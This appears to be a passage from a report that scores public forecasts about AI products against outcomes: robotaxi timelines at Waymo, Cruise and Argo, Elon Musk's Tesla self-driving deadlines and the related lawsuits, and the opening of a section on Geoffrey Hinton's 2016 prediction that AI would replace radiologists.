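Running the cars is also costly. Waymo and Cruise both built detailed maps of a city's lanes, kerbs and signals before offering rides there. They also employed remote staff to help cars that got stuck. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) analysed data that Waymo must give to California's regulator. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars in the state stopped for remote help 161,824 times, about 4 times per 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter,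 so the amount of help grew along with the driving. In addition, 47.9% of the miles were driven without a passenger and earned no fare.

Companies often blamed permits for delays, which was partly justified in California. A robotaxi firm there needs permission from one agency to run cars without a human driver and from another to charge for rides. In August 2026 Waymo was still waiting for approval to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into San Diego and Sacramento. But Arizona explicitly allowed driverless cars from March 2018, and Waymo took another two and a half years to open its driverless service to the public there. Permits therefore explain some of the delay in San Francisco but very little in Phoenix, where the cars came first.

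### Argo AI and Cruise

In 2017 Ford promised to invest $1 billion in Argo AI, a Pittsburgh start-up that would build its driverless system. Volkswagen joined later. In April 2019, well before the money ran out, Ford's chief executive, by then Jim Hackett, admitted that the industry had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive. Argo's cars began carrying Lyft passengers in Miami in December 2021, just inside Ford's deadline, but each had a safety driver and the fleet was tiny.

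On 26 October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen shut Argo down, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. Ford moved money and engineers to driver-assistance systems, which it could sell within a few years. Farley's complaint was mainly about cost and time, and Waymo had already been carrying passengers without drivers for two years, so the closure did not show that driverless cars had been a fantasy, though many people concluded that it did.

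Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, and in August 2023 California let it charge for them throughout the city at any hour. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

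A level 4 car should normally pull over after a crash. In this case, pulling over made things much worse, and a human driver would probably have known that someone was under the car. Engineers may not think to test such a rare situation until it happens.

Cruise's conduct after the crash damaged the company as much as the crash itself. It failed to tell regulators clearly that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned in November. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market.

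It is hard to tell whether Cruise's cars were dangerous overall. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, counted 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles between 2021 and 2024 that were serious enough for a typical person to report to the police. It could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because it had mileage figures only for Waymo.

### Waymo in autumn 2026

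In *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, Hong (2026) counts 15 American cities with Waymo service in late October 2026 and another 15 that the company lists as next. Waymo took four years to expand from Phoenix to San Francisco, Los Angeles and a limited service in Austin, then added most of its cities in less than two years.

Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet size. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates for each metropolitan area, including more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Across all areas, the estimates total at least 3,600 cars.

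In February 2026 Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. By September, Hubbard calculates, it was giving about 357,000 a week in California alone. California had roughly 2,100 of Waymo's 3,600 cars, so if cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national figure would have been about 610,000 a week, or 87,000 a day. The true number may be lower, because service in new cities tends to start slowly.

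Waymo's growth has been less smooth than some people expected. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected that they would probably reach a million by early 2026 if the rate continued. They reached about 400,000. In California, rides fell 3% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, partly because Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, although rides in September were still 50% higher than a year earlier.

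Waymo loses money. Its parent company, Alphabet, which also owns Google, reports Waymo's results together with those of several smaller ventures, and that group lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October, so it can afford to continue for some time.

Waymo made a new promise in February, when it said the investment would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. It was operating in six metropolitan areas at the time and had added about nine by late October. The deadline is 31 December, and Waymo will almost certainly miss it if expanding into a city means carrying passengers there.

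### How safe the cars are

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It takes its own crashes from reports it must file with the federal safety regulator, and the human rates from police records in the same cities. It leaves out freeways and adjusts the human rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report all of them to the police.

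By this method, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, roughly 183 instead of 1,024. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about 3 instead of 58. Although 3 is a small number, chance alone can't explain the gap if the human rate is right, because the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. A bigger worry is that Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and sets aside cases where it has not obtained one. Waymo also chose the method, although it publishes the data so that others can check the results.

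IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies have had to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report to the police, so the researchers read the crash reports and counted only those a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

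The study's obvious weakness is that it relies on the researchers' judgement about which crashes a reasonable person would report. At the rate the study implies, human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance. To erase Waymo's advantage, the researchers would have had to wrongly discard about 136 Waymo crashes, which seems unlikely. The human rate is also too low, because people fail to report around half of all crashes, so the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

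Waymo's advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin its rate was 4% higher, based on a small sample. Neither study provides much evidence about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so even 271 million miles would normally include only about three. There is now strong evidence, though, that Waymo's cars have a lower rate of ordinary injury crashes on city streets than human drivers.

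### How late Google and Waymo were

Brin gave himself five years in September 2012, and the public service opened just over eight years later, in October 2020, for a slippage ratio of 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6. If rides with a test driver in the car count, the ratio is 0.9. Under Consumer Watchdog's bolder version, the promise is arguably still unfulfilled because most Americans live nowhere near a Waymo, and the ratio is at least 14.2 ÷ 5 = 2.8. The ratios differ mostly because Brin's word "experience" can be read in different ways.

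Waymo's 2018 targets face a longer delay. The Jaguars were due to join the fleet from 2020, and the latest reasonable reading of "first two years" ends in December 2022, 4.8 years after Waymo set the targets. By December 2026, 8.7 years had passed and the fleet had about 18% of the planned 20,000 cars, so the ratio of elapsed to planned time is at least 1.8. Waymo can no longer meet the target as worded because Jaguar has stopped making the car, but it could still reach 20,000 vehicles of other kinds.

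The trips target was further off. Waymo was providing 87,000 rides a day, about 9% of the target of a million. If rides grew by 50% a year, as they did in California, Waymo would reach the target in 2032, with a ratio of about 3.

The target also looked unrealistic from the start. Fortune (2018) reported that the fleet of 20,000 cars could "theoretically" provide a million trips a day, but each car would have had to make 50 trips, or one every 29 minutes around the clock, with no time set aside for charging or cleaning. Waymo's cars in California each made about 24 trips a day in September 2026.

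### Whether Waymo's success redeems the others

Ford's 2021 date was about right for the industry. Waymo opened its public driverless service in Phoenix 14 months before Ford's deadline. But Ford had promised in 2016 to produce its own driverless vehicle in high volume, and it never did. People who invested in Argo because of that announcement lost their money.

These two conclusions are compatible because at least one company is much more likely to succeed than any particular company is. Suppose 35 companies are working on a technology, roughly the number in 2016, and each has an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95³⁵, or 83%, yet each chief executive who promises success has a 95% chance of being wrong. Real companies' chances aren't independent, since they share methods and suppliers, but the difference between the two probabilities of success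 is still large.

Waymo's record is evidence against the view, which some people formed after Argo and Cruise failed, that the technology would never work. It shows that Ford and GM were right about what cars would be able to do. They may have quit too early, though nobody can know whether another $10 billion would have got Cruise to where Waymo is now. Ford's and GM's scores stay the same because their claims were about deploying their own products.

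Zimmer's forecast is different because it didn't require Lyft to build the cars, so Waymo could in principle have made it come true. Lyft provided more than 800 million rides in 2024, or over two million a day. If every Waymo passenger in September 2026, five years after Zimmer's first deadline, had booked through Lyft, their rides would have equaled about 4% of Lyft's daily total in 2024.

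## Tesla's deadlines for full self-driving and robotaxis, 2014 to 2026

Elon Musk, chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla, has set target dates for driverless cars almost every year since 2013, probably more often than any other executive has for a single AI product. Most other companies that promised driverless cars named one or two target years and then stopped setting dates. Nearly all of Musk's dates passed while Tesla's customers still had to watch the road. In January 2026, Tesla began carrying some passengers with no employee in the car, and by December it was doing so in parts of eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida.

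The table lists the best-known claims. Musk made at least 20 others, most of which repeat one of these with a new date.

| Date | Promise | Deadline | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Motorway driving on autopilot, "for sure" | End of 2015 | Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015 | Hit |
| October 2014 | Owners can sleep until they arrive | End of 2023 | Drivers still had to watch the road | Miss |
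| October 2015 | A fully autonomous car in about three years | October 2018 | The same | Miss |
| October 2016 | Los Angeles to New York without a touch | End of 2017 | No such drive | Miss |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving "next year" | End of 2019 | Drivers still had to watch the road | Miss |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | None | Miss |
| July 2020 | "Basic functionality" for level 5 | End of 2020 | Level 2 | Miss |
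| January 2021 | More reliable than a human driver | End of 2021 | Level 2 | Miss |
| July 2023 | Level 4 or 5 | End of 2023 | Level 2 | Miss |
| January 2025 | Unsupervised paid rides in Austin in June | End of June 2025 | Paid rides with a monitor in each car | Miss |
| June 2025 | A new car drives itself to its buyer on 28 June | 28 June 2025 | It did | Hit |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population | End of 2025 | Two areas, with staff in the cars | Miss |
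| January 2026 | Cybercab production starts in April | End of April 2026 | It did, very slowly | Hit |
| April 2025 | Millions of Teslas driving fully autonomously | End of 2026 | About 2,000 registered in Texas | Open |
| January 2026 | Autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the US | End of 2026 | Parts of eight metropolitan areas | Open |
| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving works "everywhere on Earth" | End of 2027 | | Open |

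Several of these claims are hedged with "I think" or "probably", and a forecaster who is 75% sure should be wrong a quarter of the time. The table still scores them because "probably" means more likely than not, and the hedged claims missed by a wide margin.

### The first forecasts, 2014 to 2016

One of Musk's earliest promises came true. In October 2014 he said Teslas would handle motorways the next year, and in October 2015 Tesla released Autopilot, which steered and controlled the speed while the driver watched. In June 2014 he had been confident of having it in less than a year, so by that earlier estimate Autopilot was at least four months late.

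In October 2014 Musk also gave 2023 as the date for something much harder, a car in which you could "go to sleep and wake up at your destination". A year later he said Tesla would have a fully autonomous car in about three years, and in December 2015 he said about two.

The forecast that allowed the most time was the most accurate. The closest Tesla has come to fulfilling any of them is a robotaxi with no employee inside, which first carried passengers in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. If that counts, the slippage ratio is about 1.2 for the 2014 forecast, 3.4 for October 2015 and 5 for December 2015. If only a car that a customer can own and sleep in counts, all three are still unfulfilled. Musk brought his predicted date forward by about six years within 14 months, when Tesla's actual product was a driver-assistance system for motorways.

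In June 2016 Musk called autonomous driving "a basically solved problem" and said that complete autonomy was less than two years away. He thought regulators would take at least another year. This claim is clearer than most because it separates the date for the technology, June 2018 at the latest, from the date for regulatory approval.

### The coast-to-coast drive

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Musk said he felt "pretty good" about the goal of having a Tesla drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls or even the charger. In April 2017 he expected the trip that November or December. In February 2018 he gave himself "three months, six months at the outside", and in May 2019 he moved the date to the end of that year.

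The test Musk had set was much harder than a short ride around a city, and it needed far better software than Tesla had. A car that needs help once every 1,000 miles on average would complete only about 6% of 2,800-mile trips across the country without help.

The trip may have happened since. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* quotes a reader who wrote that it appeared to have taken place nine years later, with people charging the car. If so, the slippage ratio is about 7.5, but one reader's comment is weak evidence.

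Tesla also released a video in late 2016 that appeared to show a car driving itself. Customers who saw it then could not have known how far off the product was. Hetzner (2024) writes in *Elon Musk predicts Tesla cars will be able to self-drive* that Tesla presented the software as needing only fine-tuning, and that a lead engineer later told a court the company had doctored the video at Musk's request.

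### A million robotaxis in 2020

In February 2019 Musk said Tesla's self-driving would be "feature complete" that year, meaning that a car could find its owner in a car park and drive all the way to a destination without intervention. "That is not a question mark," he added. At a presentation for investors on 22 April, he said he felt "very confident" that Tesla would have robotaxis in 2020, though not everywhere, because some regulators would not have approved them. He also said that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road".

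Musk expected the million robotaxis to come from Tesla's customers, who would lend their own cars to a ride-hailing network once new software let the cars drive unsupervised. Tesla delivered about 867,000 cars in 2019 and 2020, so with those it had sold earlier, there were enough cars to reach a million.

This plan made the forecast close to all or nothing. Tesla would have no robotaxis until its software was safe enough to run unsupervised, whereas a carmaker that falls behind on a factory still produces some cars. Tesla had no robotaxis at the end of 2020. By 4 December 2026, 4.5 times the promised time had passed, and Texas had registered 1,958 Tesla robotaxis, about 0.2% of the million forecast.

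In a 2017 talk, Musk pointed out that a system that works 99.9% of the time isn't good enough, because nobody would sleep in a car that crashes on one trip in a thousand. But he underestimated how long it would take to get from a car that usually works to one that almost never fails.

### The yearly renewals

In April 2020 Musk said the robotaxi software was "still looking good for this year" and that regulatory approval was "the big unknown". But the software still needed a driver watching, so Tesla had nothing ready for regulators to approve, and the claim is a miss.

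Musk gave further dates in most years. In January 2021 he said he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a person by December. In April 2022 he thought Tesla's cameras and neural networks would match human ability that year. In July 2023 he expected level 4 or 5 by December, then said of a similar forecast, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time."

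Tesla improved the software throughout. It gave a test version to a small group of customers in October 2020 and to every North American buyer of the package in November 2022. In 2024 it released version 12, which replaced driving rules written by engineers with a single neural network that takes in video and controls the car. Hetzner reported growing confidence that unsupervised driving was now only a matter of time, because further progress seemed to depend on how fast Tesla could train the network.

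The gap was still large. In October 2024 Musk posted that the software would "soon" go more than 10,000 miles between critical interventions, which he called a year's driving for most people. Tesla published no data to support this. Hetzner found only a website where owners volunteer their own figures, which suggested about 125 miles between interventions of any kind. Many interventions are minor, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Even 10,000 miles would not have been enough for a car to drive without a person ready to intervene. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. If only one critical intervention in ten prevented such a crash, a car without a driver would crash about five times as often as people do.

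This may explain why full self-driving kept looking close. An owner whose car goes from needing help every day to needing it once a month sees real, enormous progress. But nobody can tell by driving the car whether its next serious mistake is 10,000 miles away or a million.

### The robotaxi service

In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla would launch unsupervised driving as a paid service in Austin in June. The service opened on 22 June with about ten cars, each with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat, according to Hudson Labs (2026), a company that sells research tools. The employee could stop the car with a button. Musk had the month right, but the driving was still supervised because someone was responsible for watching the road.

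On 23 July 2025 Musk said Tesla would probably have autonomous ride-hailing for "probably half the population of the U.S. by the end of the year", or about 170 million people. At year's end Tesla was operating in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, which together have about 9 million people, and the Bay Area cars had a driver at the wheel. Musk had made the goal subject to regulatory approval, but the need for approval can't explain the whole shortfall, because Tesla already had permission to carry passengers in Austin and still kept monitors in the cars there.

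Tesla began removing the monitors from a few of its Austin cars in January 2026. That was seven months later than Musk had promised a year earlier, a slippage ratio of about 2.4. In September 2025 he had said there should be no safety driver by the end of the year, and Tesla missed that date by only a few weeks. This was a real improvement, since his earlier predictions about this product were off by years.

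Tesla has expanded its robotaxi service more slowly than planned, but steadily. In January 2026 it said it would add seven cities in the first half of the year. It opened in Dallas and Houston in April, in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and in Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. All seven run without an employee in the car, but the Bay Area service still has drivers. The eight unsupervised areas, including Austin, cover about 1,600 square miles, with 690 in Austin and only 24 in Tampa. Even counting everyone in these metropolitan areas, they would serve about 34 million people, or a tenth of the American population.

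Tesla's newest robotaxi is the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. In October 2024 Musk promised production in 2026, and Tesla met that date. Cybercabs began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026 and in Dallas on 19 November. Of the 1,958 Tesla robotaxis registered in Texas in early December, 1,224 were Cybercabs and the rest were Model Y cars. Registration only permits a car to operate, so far fewer may carry passengers on a given day. Waymo gives more than 500,000 rides a week, and trend's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026) calls it the clear market leader.

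The Cybercab also has a legal problem because American rules generally require a foot-operated brake pedal. A manufacturer can apply for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles, but trend reports that Tesla didn't apply and instead certified that the car meets the standards. The federal road safety regulator opened an audit of that certification on the day the Austin rides began. In October the regulator was also looking into allegations that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones.

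There is little good evidence on how safe the robotaxis are. In January 2026 the news site Electrek estimated that they crashed about once every 55,000 miles, compared with about once every 200,000 for human drivers when unreported crashes are included. The fleet was small at the time, and most of its cars still had safety monitors. At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, the company said the fleet had covered more than 10 million autonomous miles, and Musk said he knew of "zero injuries". Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) notes that these figures are Tesla's own and unaudited.

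If these figures are right, they are impressive. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses for its own cities, people would have had about 38 injury crashes over 10 million miles. But the mileage needs explaining, because in October Tesla had put the unsupervised total at 3.3 million. Adding 6.7 million miles in about six weeks would have required an average of about 115 miles a day for each vehicle on the Texas register, which is possible for taxis that run around the clock. The total may also include miles with an employee on board. Another reader quoted by CleanTechnica had warned that Tesla tends to mix those in.

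### "Everywhere on Earth next year"

At the same meeting, Musk said he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). According to Trend, he also said he would be "shocked" if it didn't, and that availability would depend on regulators.

Because Musk gave a probability of 99%, this promise can have a true Brier score. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, it will score 0.0001 if it comes true and 0.98 if it fails. Someone who is 99% confident should be wrong once in a hundred such forecasts. Since 2019 Musk has called at least five dated forecasts about unsupervised driving "certain" or said he was "confident" of them, and all five missed. If "confident" meant only 80% and the forecasts were independent, five misses in a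 row would happen about once in 3,000 times. They weren't independent, because they all came from the belief that the software was nearly finished, but the new forecast comes from the same belief.

The claim will be hard to judge because it is about what the software can do. Most countries don't allow a Tesla to run without a driver, so nobody can observe whether the software "works" there, and Musk didn't say how reliable it would have to be. The claim will have failed on any reasonable reading if Tesla still tells its customers to watch the road at the end of 2027, even where the law doesn't require it.

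Tesla's current product is still a long way from full self-driving. The software in customers' cars, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a good level 2 system, which means the driver must supervise it. In May 2026 the federal regulator said recent Model Ys were the first cars to pass its new benchmark for driver assistance. Ehsan reports that nine European Union countries have approved the software and that it has more than 100,000 customers there, but they too must supervise it. On an earnings call in October, Tesla said that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars by the middle of 2027. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that Tesla had usually given the end of the following year as its deadline.

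Musk was more cautious when a shareholder at the December meeting asked about owning a Cybercab. "The taxi life is a hard life," he replied. Tesla plans to sell a few Cybercabs to customers in December for about $30,000 plus $300 a month, but it hasn't finished the software that would let owners free a stuck car. Tesla's staff now move stuck cars remotely, and Musk said it would be dangerous to let everyone do this. A Cybercab also works only inside mapped service areas, and it has no steering wheel for driving anywhere else.

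When Musk made the forecast, Tesla was worth $1.68 trillion, about 196 times the profit analysts expect for 2027. Ehsan argues that investors who pay this price are already assuming Musk's driverless timetable is right.

### How his other promises turned out

Musk's standard defence is that he delivers late but does deliver. Reuters reports that he has called himself pathologically optimistic and said that delivering in the end is "the important thing". In 2023 he called himself the "boy who cried FSD" (Full Self-Driving). His promises about Tesla's other products can serve as a test of this defence.

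Hudson Labs has compiled 151 of Musk's public predictions about Tesla, made between February 2019 and May 2026, with a deadline, an outcome and links to evidence for each. Its scoring is strict, and a prediction that came true late counts as a "No". In January 2020, Musk said that Tesla should comfortably exceed 500,000 deliveries that year. Tesla delivered 499,550, which Hudson Labs counts as a miss. The list partly advertises the company's platform, and a long run of failures attracts attention. But readers can check the evidence for each prediction, and the list also includes unremarkable successes, such as a factory site that Tesla announced on time.

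The 47 predictions made by January 2022 are the best test of the defence, because they have had more than four years to come true late. Hudson Labs leaves three of them unscored, two because their deadlines are still years away. The other 44, sorted by type, turned out as follows.

| Type of prediction | Scored | On time | Late | Not as worded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving and robotaxis | 11 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
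| Other launches, openings and milestones | 17 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Other figures, such as sales, output and prices | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |

Musk correctly predicted that Tesla would release a limited test version of its self-driving software on 20 October 2020, his only driving prediction to come true on time. The software still needed supervision, so he made no correct on-time prediction about what cars could do by themselves. He also said Tesla could have robotaxis in some markets in 2021, which Hudson Labs counts as fulfilled late, by the Austin launch with safety monitors. The scoring used for other executives would exclude that prediction because Musk said "could", leaving nine misses out of ten driving predictions.

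On strict scoring, the rest of his record isn't much better. Of his 33 other predictions, 7 (21%) came true on time, compared with 1 of 11 (9%) for driving. With so few cases, the difference could easily be luck. If the eight hits had fallen at random among the 44 predictions, driving would have had one or none about a third of the time.

The promises outside driving differ in that every launch, opening or milestone eventually happened, so Musk's defence is sound for them. Tesla delivered the first Model S Plaid cars ten days after the end of the month Musk had named, opened its Berlin factory about three months late, and delivered the first Cybertruck pickups 23 months late. The median slippage ratio for the 12 late ones was about 1.6. Three of the 12 are different dates for the same battery presentation, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

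Tesla has also missed Musk's targets for price, range and production. The cheapest Cybertruck cost $60,990 at launch instead of the announced $39,900, and its range was about 340 miles at most instead of the announced 500-plus. Musk aimed for 1,000 solar roofs a week by the end of 2020, but the best quarter up to early 2023 averaged about 32 a week. Some targets were only slightly too early. Tesla failed to deliver 500,000 cars in 2019 or 2020 but delivered 936,000 in 2021. Tesla has never met others, such as a fully autonomous car for $25,000.

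Two Tesla vehicles outside this sample also missed their deadlines. In 2017 Musk announced a new Roadster sports car for 2020, but it hasn't launched, and Tesla now plans to start production in 2028. The Semi, a lorry he announced at the same time, was due in 2019 but didn't reach production until October 2022, so it took about 2.3 times as long as promised.

Musk saw self-driving as a product that Tesla would finish and then release. Permits, suppliers or machines can delay a factory, but the people building it can usually see what remains to be done. Nobody knew how much work remained on the driving software, because engineers kept discovering new ways for the car to fail. That is probably why Musk's factories were months late and his driverless cars were years late, although he set optimistic dates for both.

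### How American law treated the forecasts

Missing a public deadline isn't illegal in itself. Investors who sue over a forecast have to overcome two protections. The first is the safe harbour in a 1995 law that limits investor lawsuits. It protects a "forward-looking statement", such as a sales target, if the company attaches a meaningful warning that things may turn out differently, or if the investors can't show that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The second is "puffery", which covers boasts so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on them.

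Tesla had benefited from the safe harbour before the courts considered its driving forecasts. In 2017 it said it would be able to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week, and factory staff told Musk this was unreasonable. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* explains why investors lost their appeal in January 2021. The court held that the safe harbour covers a goal even when it rests on assumptions about present facts, and that internal disagreement doesn't by itself prove intent to deceive. The safe harbour can therefore protect an executive who rejects his engineers' doubts, provided he doesn't know the engineers are right.

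The main investor case over self-driving began in February 2023. According to *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal*, the investors complained about statements made between 2019 and 2023. A federal judge dismissed the case in autumn 2024. Hawkins (2024) reports that the judge considered many of Musk's claims "corporate puffery" and others forward-looking, and found that the investors had failed to show "deliberate recklessness".

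An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 2 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025), the judges noted that Tesla told drivers to stay fully attentive, and they took Musk to mean that "a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it". That reading was generous, since Musk had repeatedly forecast cars that would need no driver. But the court was deciding whether he had misled investors about the existing product, not whether his deadlines were realistic.

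A second group of investors sued in Texas in August 2025. CFO Dive reports that they accuse Musk and two finance chiefs of hiding risks in the technology from people who bought shares between April 2023 and 22 June 2025, the day the Austin service opened. In April 2026 Tesla asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" in California. That request is the latest step listed on Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al*.

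Regulators had more success, because they challenged how Tesla described cars it was already selling. Transport Topics' *Tesla Clears Hurdle in Suit Over Self-Driving Tech* reported in 2024 that a case by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was going ahead, and that federal prosecutors and the financial regulator were investigating similar claims. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled buyers. It threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state unless the company changed its marketing. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" there, and in February 2026 the DMV decided not to suspend the licence.

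The buyers' case also depends on a statement about the present. From October 2016 Tesla's website said that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. Thomas LoSavio saw a statement by Musk saying the same, and another about how far a Tesla could go with nobody in the driver's seat. A few months later he paid an extra $8,000 for the driving features, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). He sued for fraud and negligence and, according to *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025), under three California consumer laws. Neither protection for forecasts helps Tesla much here, because whether a car has the necessary hardware is already a fact on the day it is sold.

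In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin let thousands of Californian buyers sue Tesla as a group. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims, Judge Rules* (2025) reports that one of her reasons was Tesla's failure to "demonstrate a long-distance autonomous drive with any of its vehicles". The deadline for the coast-to-coast trip had passed almost eight years earlier.

On 16 October 2026 an appeals court threw out her order. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the court found that the buyers couldn't show they had all seen the hardware claim before paying. It didn't decide whether the claim was true. Tesla denies misleading anyone, and the case continues. LoSavio and the other buyers can still sue individually, but proving what a car's sensors can do takes expert witnesses, who would soon cost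 more than $8,000.

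## The prediction that AI would replace radiologists, 2016 to 2026

In the autumn of 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on examples, would soon outdo the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Other people kept repeating his forecast, whereas Musk renewed his driving forecasts himself. Hinton's research made much of today's AI possible, and he later won a Nobel Prize. He was not a company leader, but the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* describes him as an emeritus professor there who also worked for Google.

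### What Hinton said

The economist Joshua Gans was at the Toronto conference where Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." The prominent AI researchers Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio were on stage with Hinton, and Gans remembers no pushback. According to Smith (2025), in *Why do we still have so many radiologists?*, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them in five years. He added, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

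Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than radiologists. His comparison of radiologists to a coyote about to fall implies that they would also be replaced. His advice to "stop training radiologists" can only be judged by asking what would have happened if people had taken it. Gans thinks the forecast about reading scans was within Hinton's expertise, but that the advice depended on many things outside it.

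Hinton gave a range, so his deadline is the later date, autumn 2026.

| Part | Deadline | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning does better than radiologists | Autumn 2026 | It did for many single conditions, but not across the range of scans | Miss on the plain reading |
| Radiologists lose their jobs (implied) | Autumn 2026 | The US had about 10% more of them, and a shortage | Miss |
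| "Stop training radiologists" | None | Training programmes offered a record number of places | Advice, so no score |

The capability claim is the hardest to score because it depends on which tasks Hinton meant. Within about a year, software was better than radiologists at finding one disease in one kind of scan, but when his ten years ran out it was still not better at reading whatever scans a hospital produces. The natural interpretation is that he meant the full range of scans, since a program that finds only pneumonia would be no reason to stop training radiologists. A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* also took him to mean that by November 2026 software could replace radiologists completely, setting aside any legal requirement for a trained physician.

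Others made similar forecasts. Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence* quotes Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher at Stanford University, as saying that a radiologist "may now be in greater danger of being replaced by a machine" than the radiologist's own assistant. This report does not score that claim because Ng said "may". In 2017 the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel said radiologists would soon be out of work, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input*.

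Some hospital executives now think AI can replace many radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals: "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." David Lubarsky, another hospital chief on the same panel, later said that people had misrepresented his narrower view. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes him as saying that AI is right 99.97% of the time on low-risk patients with "an essentially negative scan". That figure doesn't measure how often the software misses disease. A program that called every scan normal would be right about all the negative ones, and a hospital doesn't know which scans are negative until someone has read them.

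### Software reading alone

Software soon beat radiologists at a narrow task. In 2017, researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that the model detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists and can classify a new scan in under a second.

The best evidence for the broader claim came weeks before the deadline, on 18 September 2026, when the Chinese company Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, and a hospital at Zhejiang University published a model called RADAR in *Science*. Most earlier models learned one disease at a time from scans that experts had marked up by hand, which DAMO says usually took two years per disease. RADAR learned instead from reports doctors had already written. It first locates the liver, pancreas and other organs, then matches each one with the part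 of the report about it, so that healthy tissue doesn't obscure a small abnormality. The paper, *RADAR*, describes training the model on more than 400,000 CT scans of the abdomen, which combine X-rays into cross-sections of the body.

The researchers then compared RADAR with 26 radiologists from 14 institutions, using scans from 300 patients. According to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report, RADAR performed better on average than 23 of the 26, including 8 of the 11 senior radiologists. The other three senior radiologists did slightly better than RADAR.

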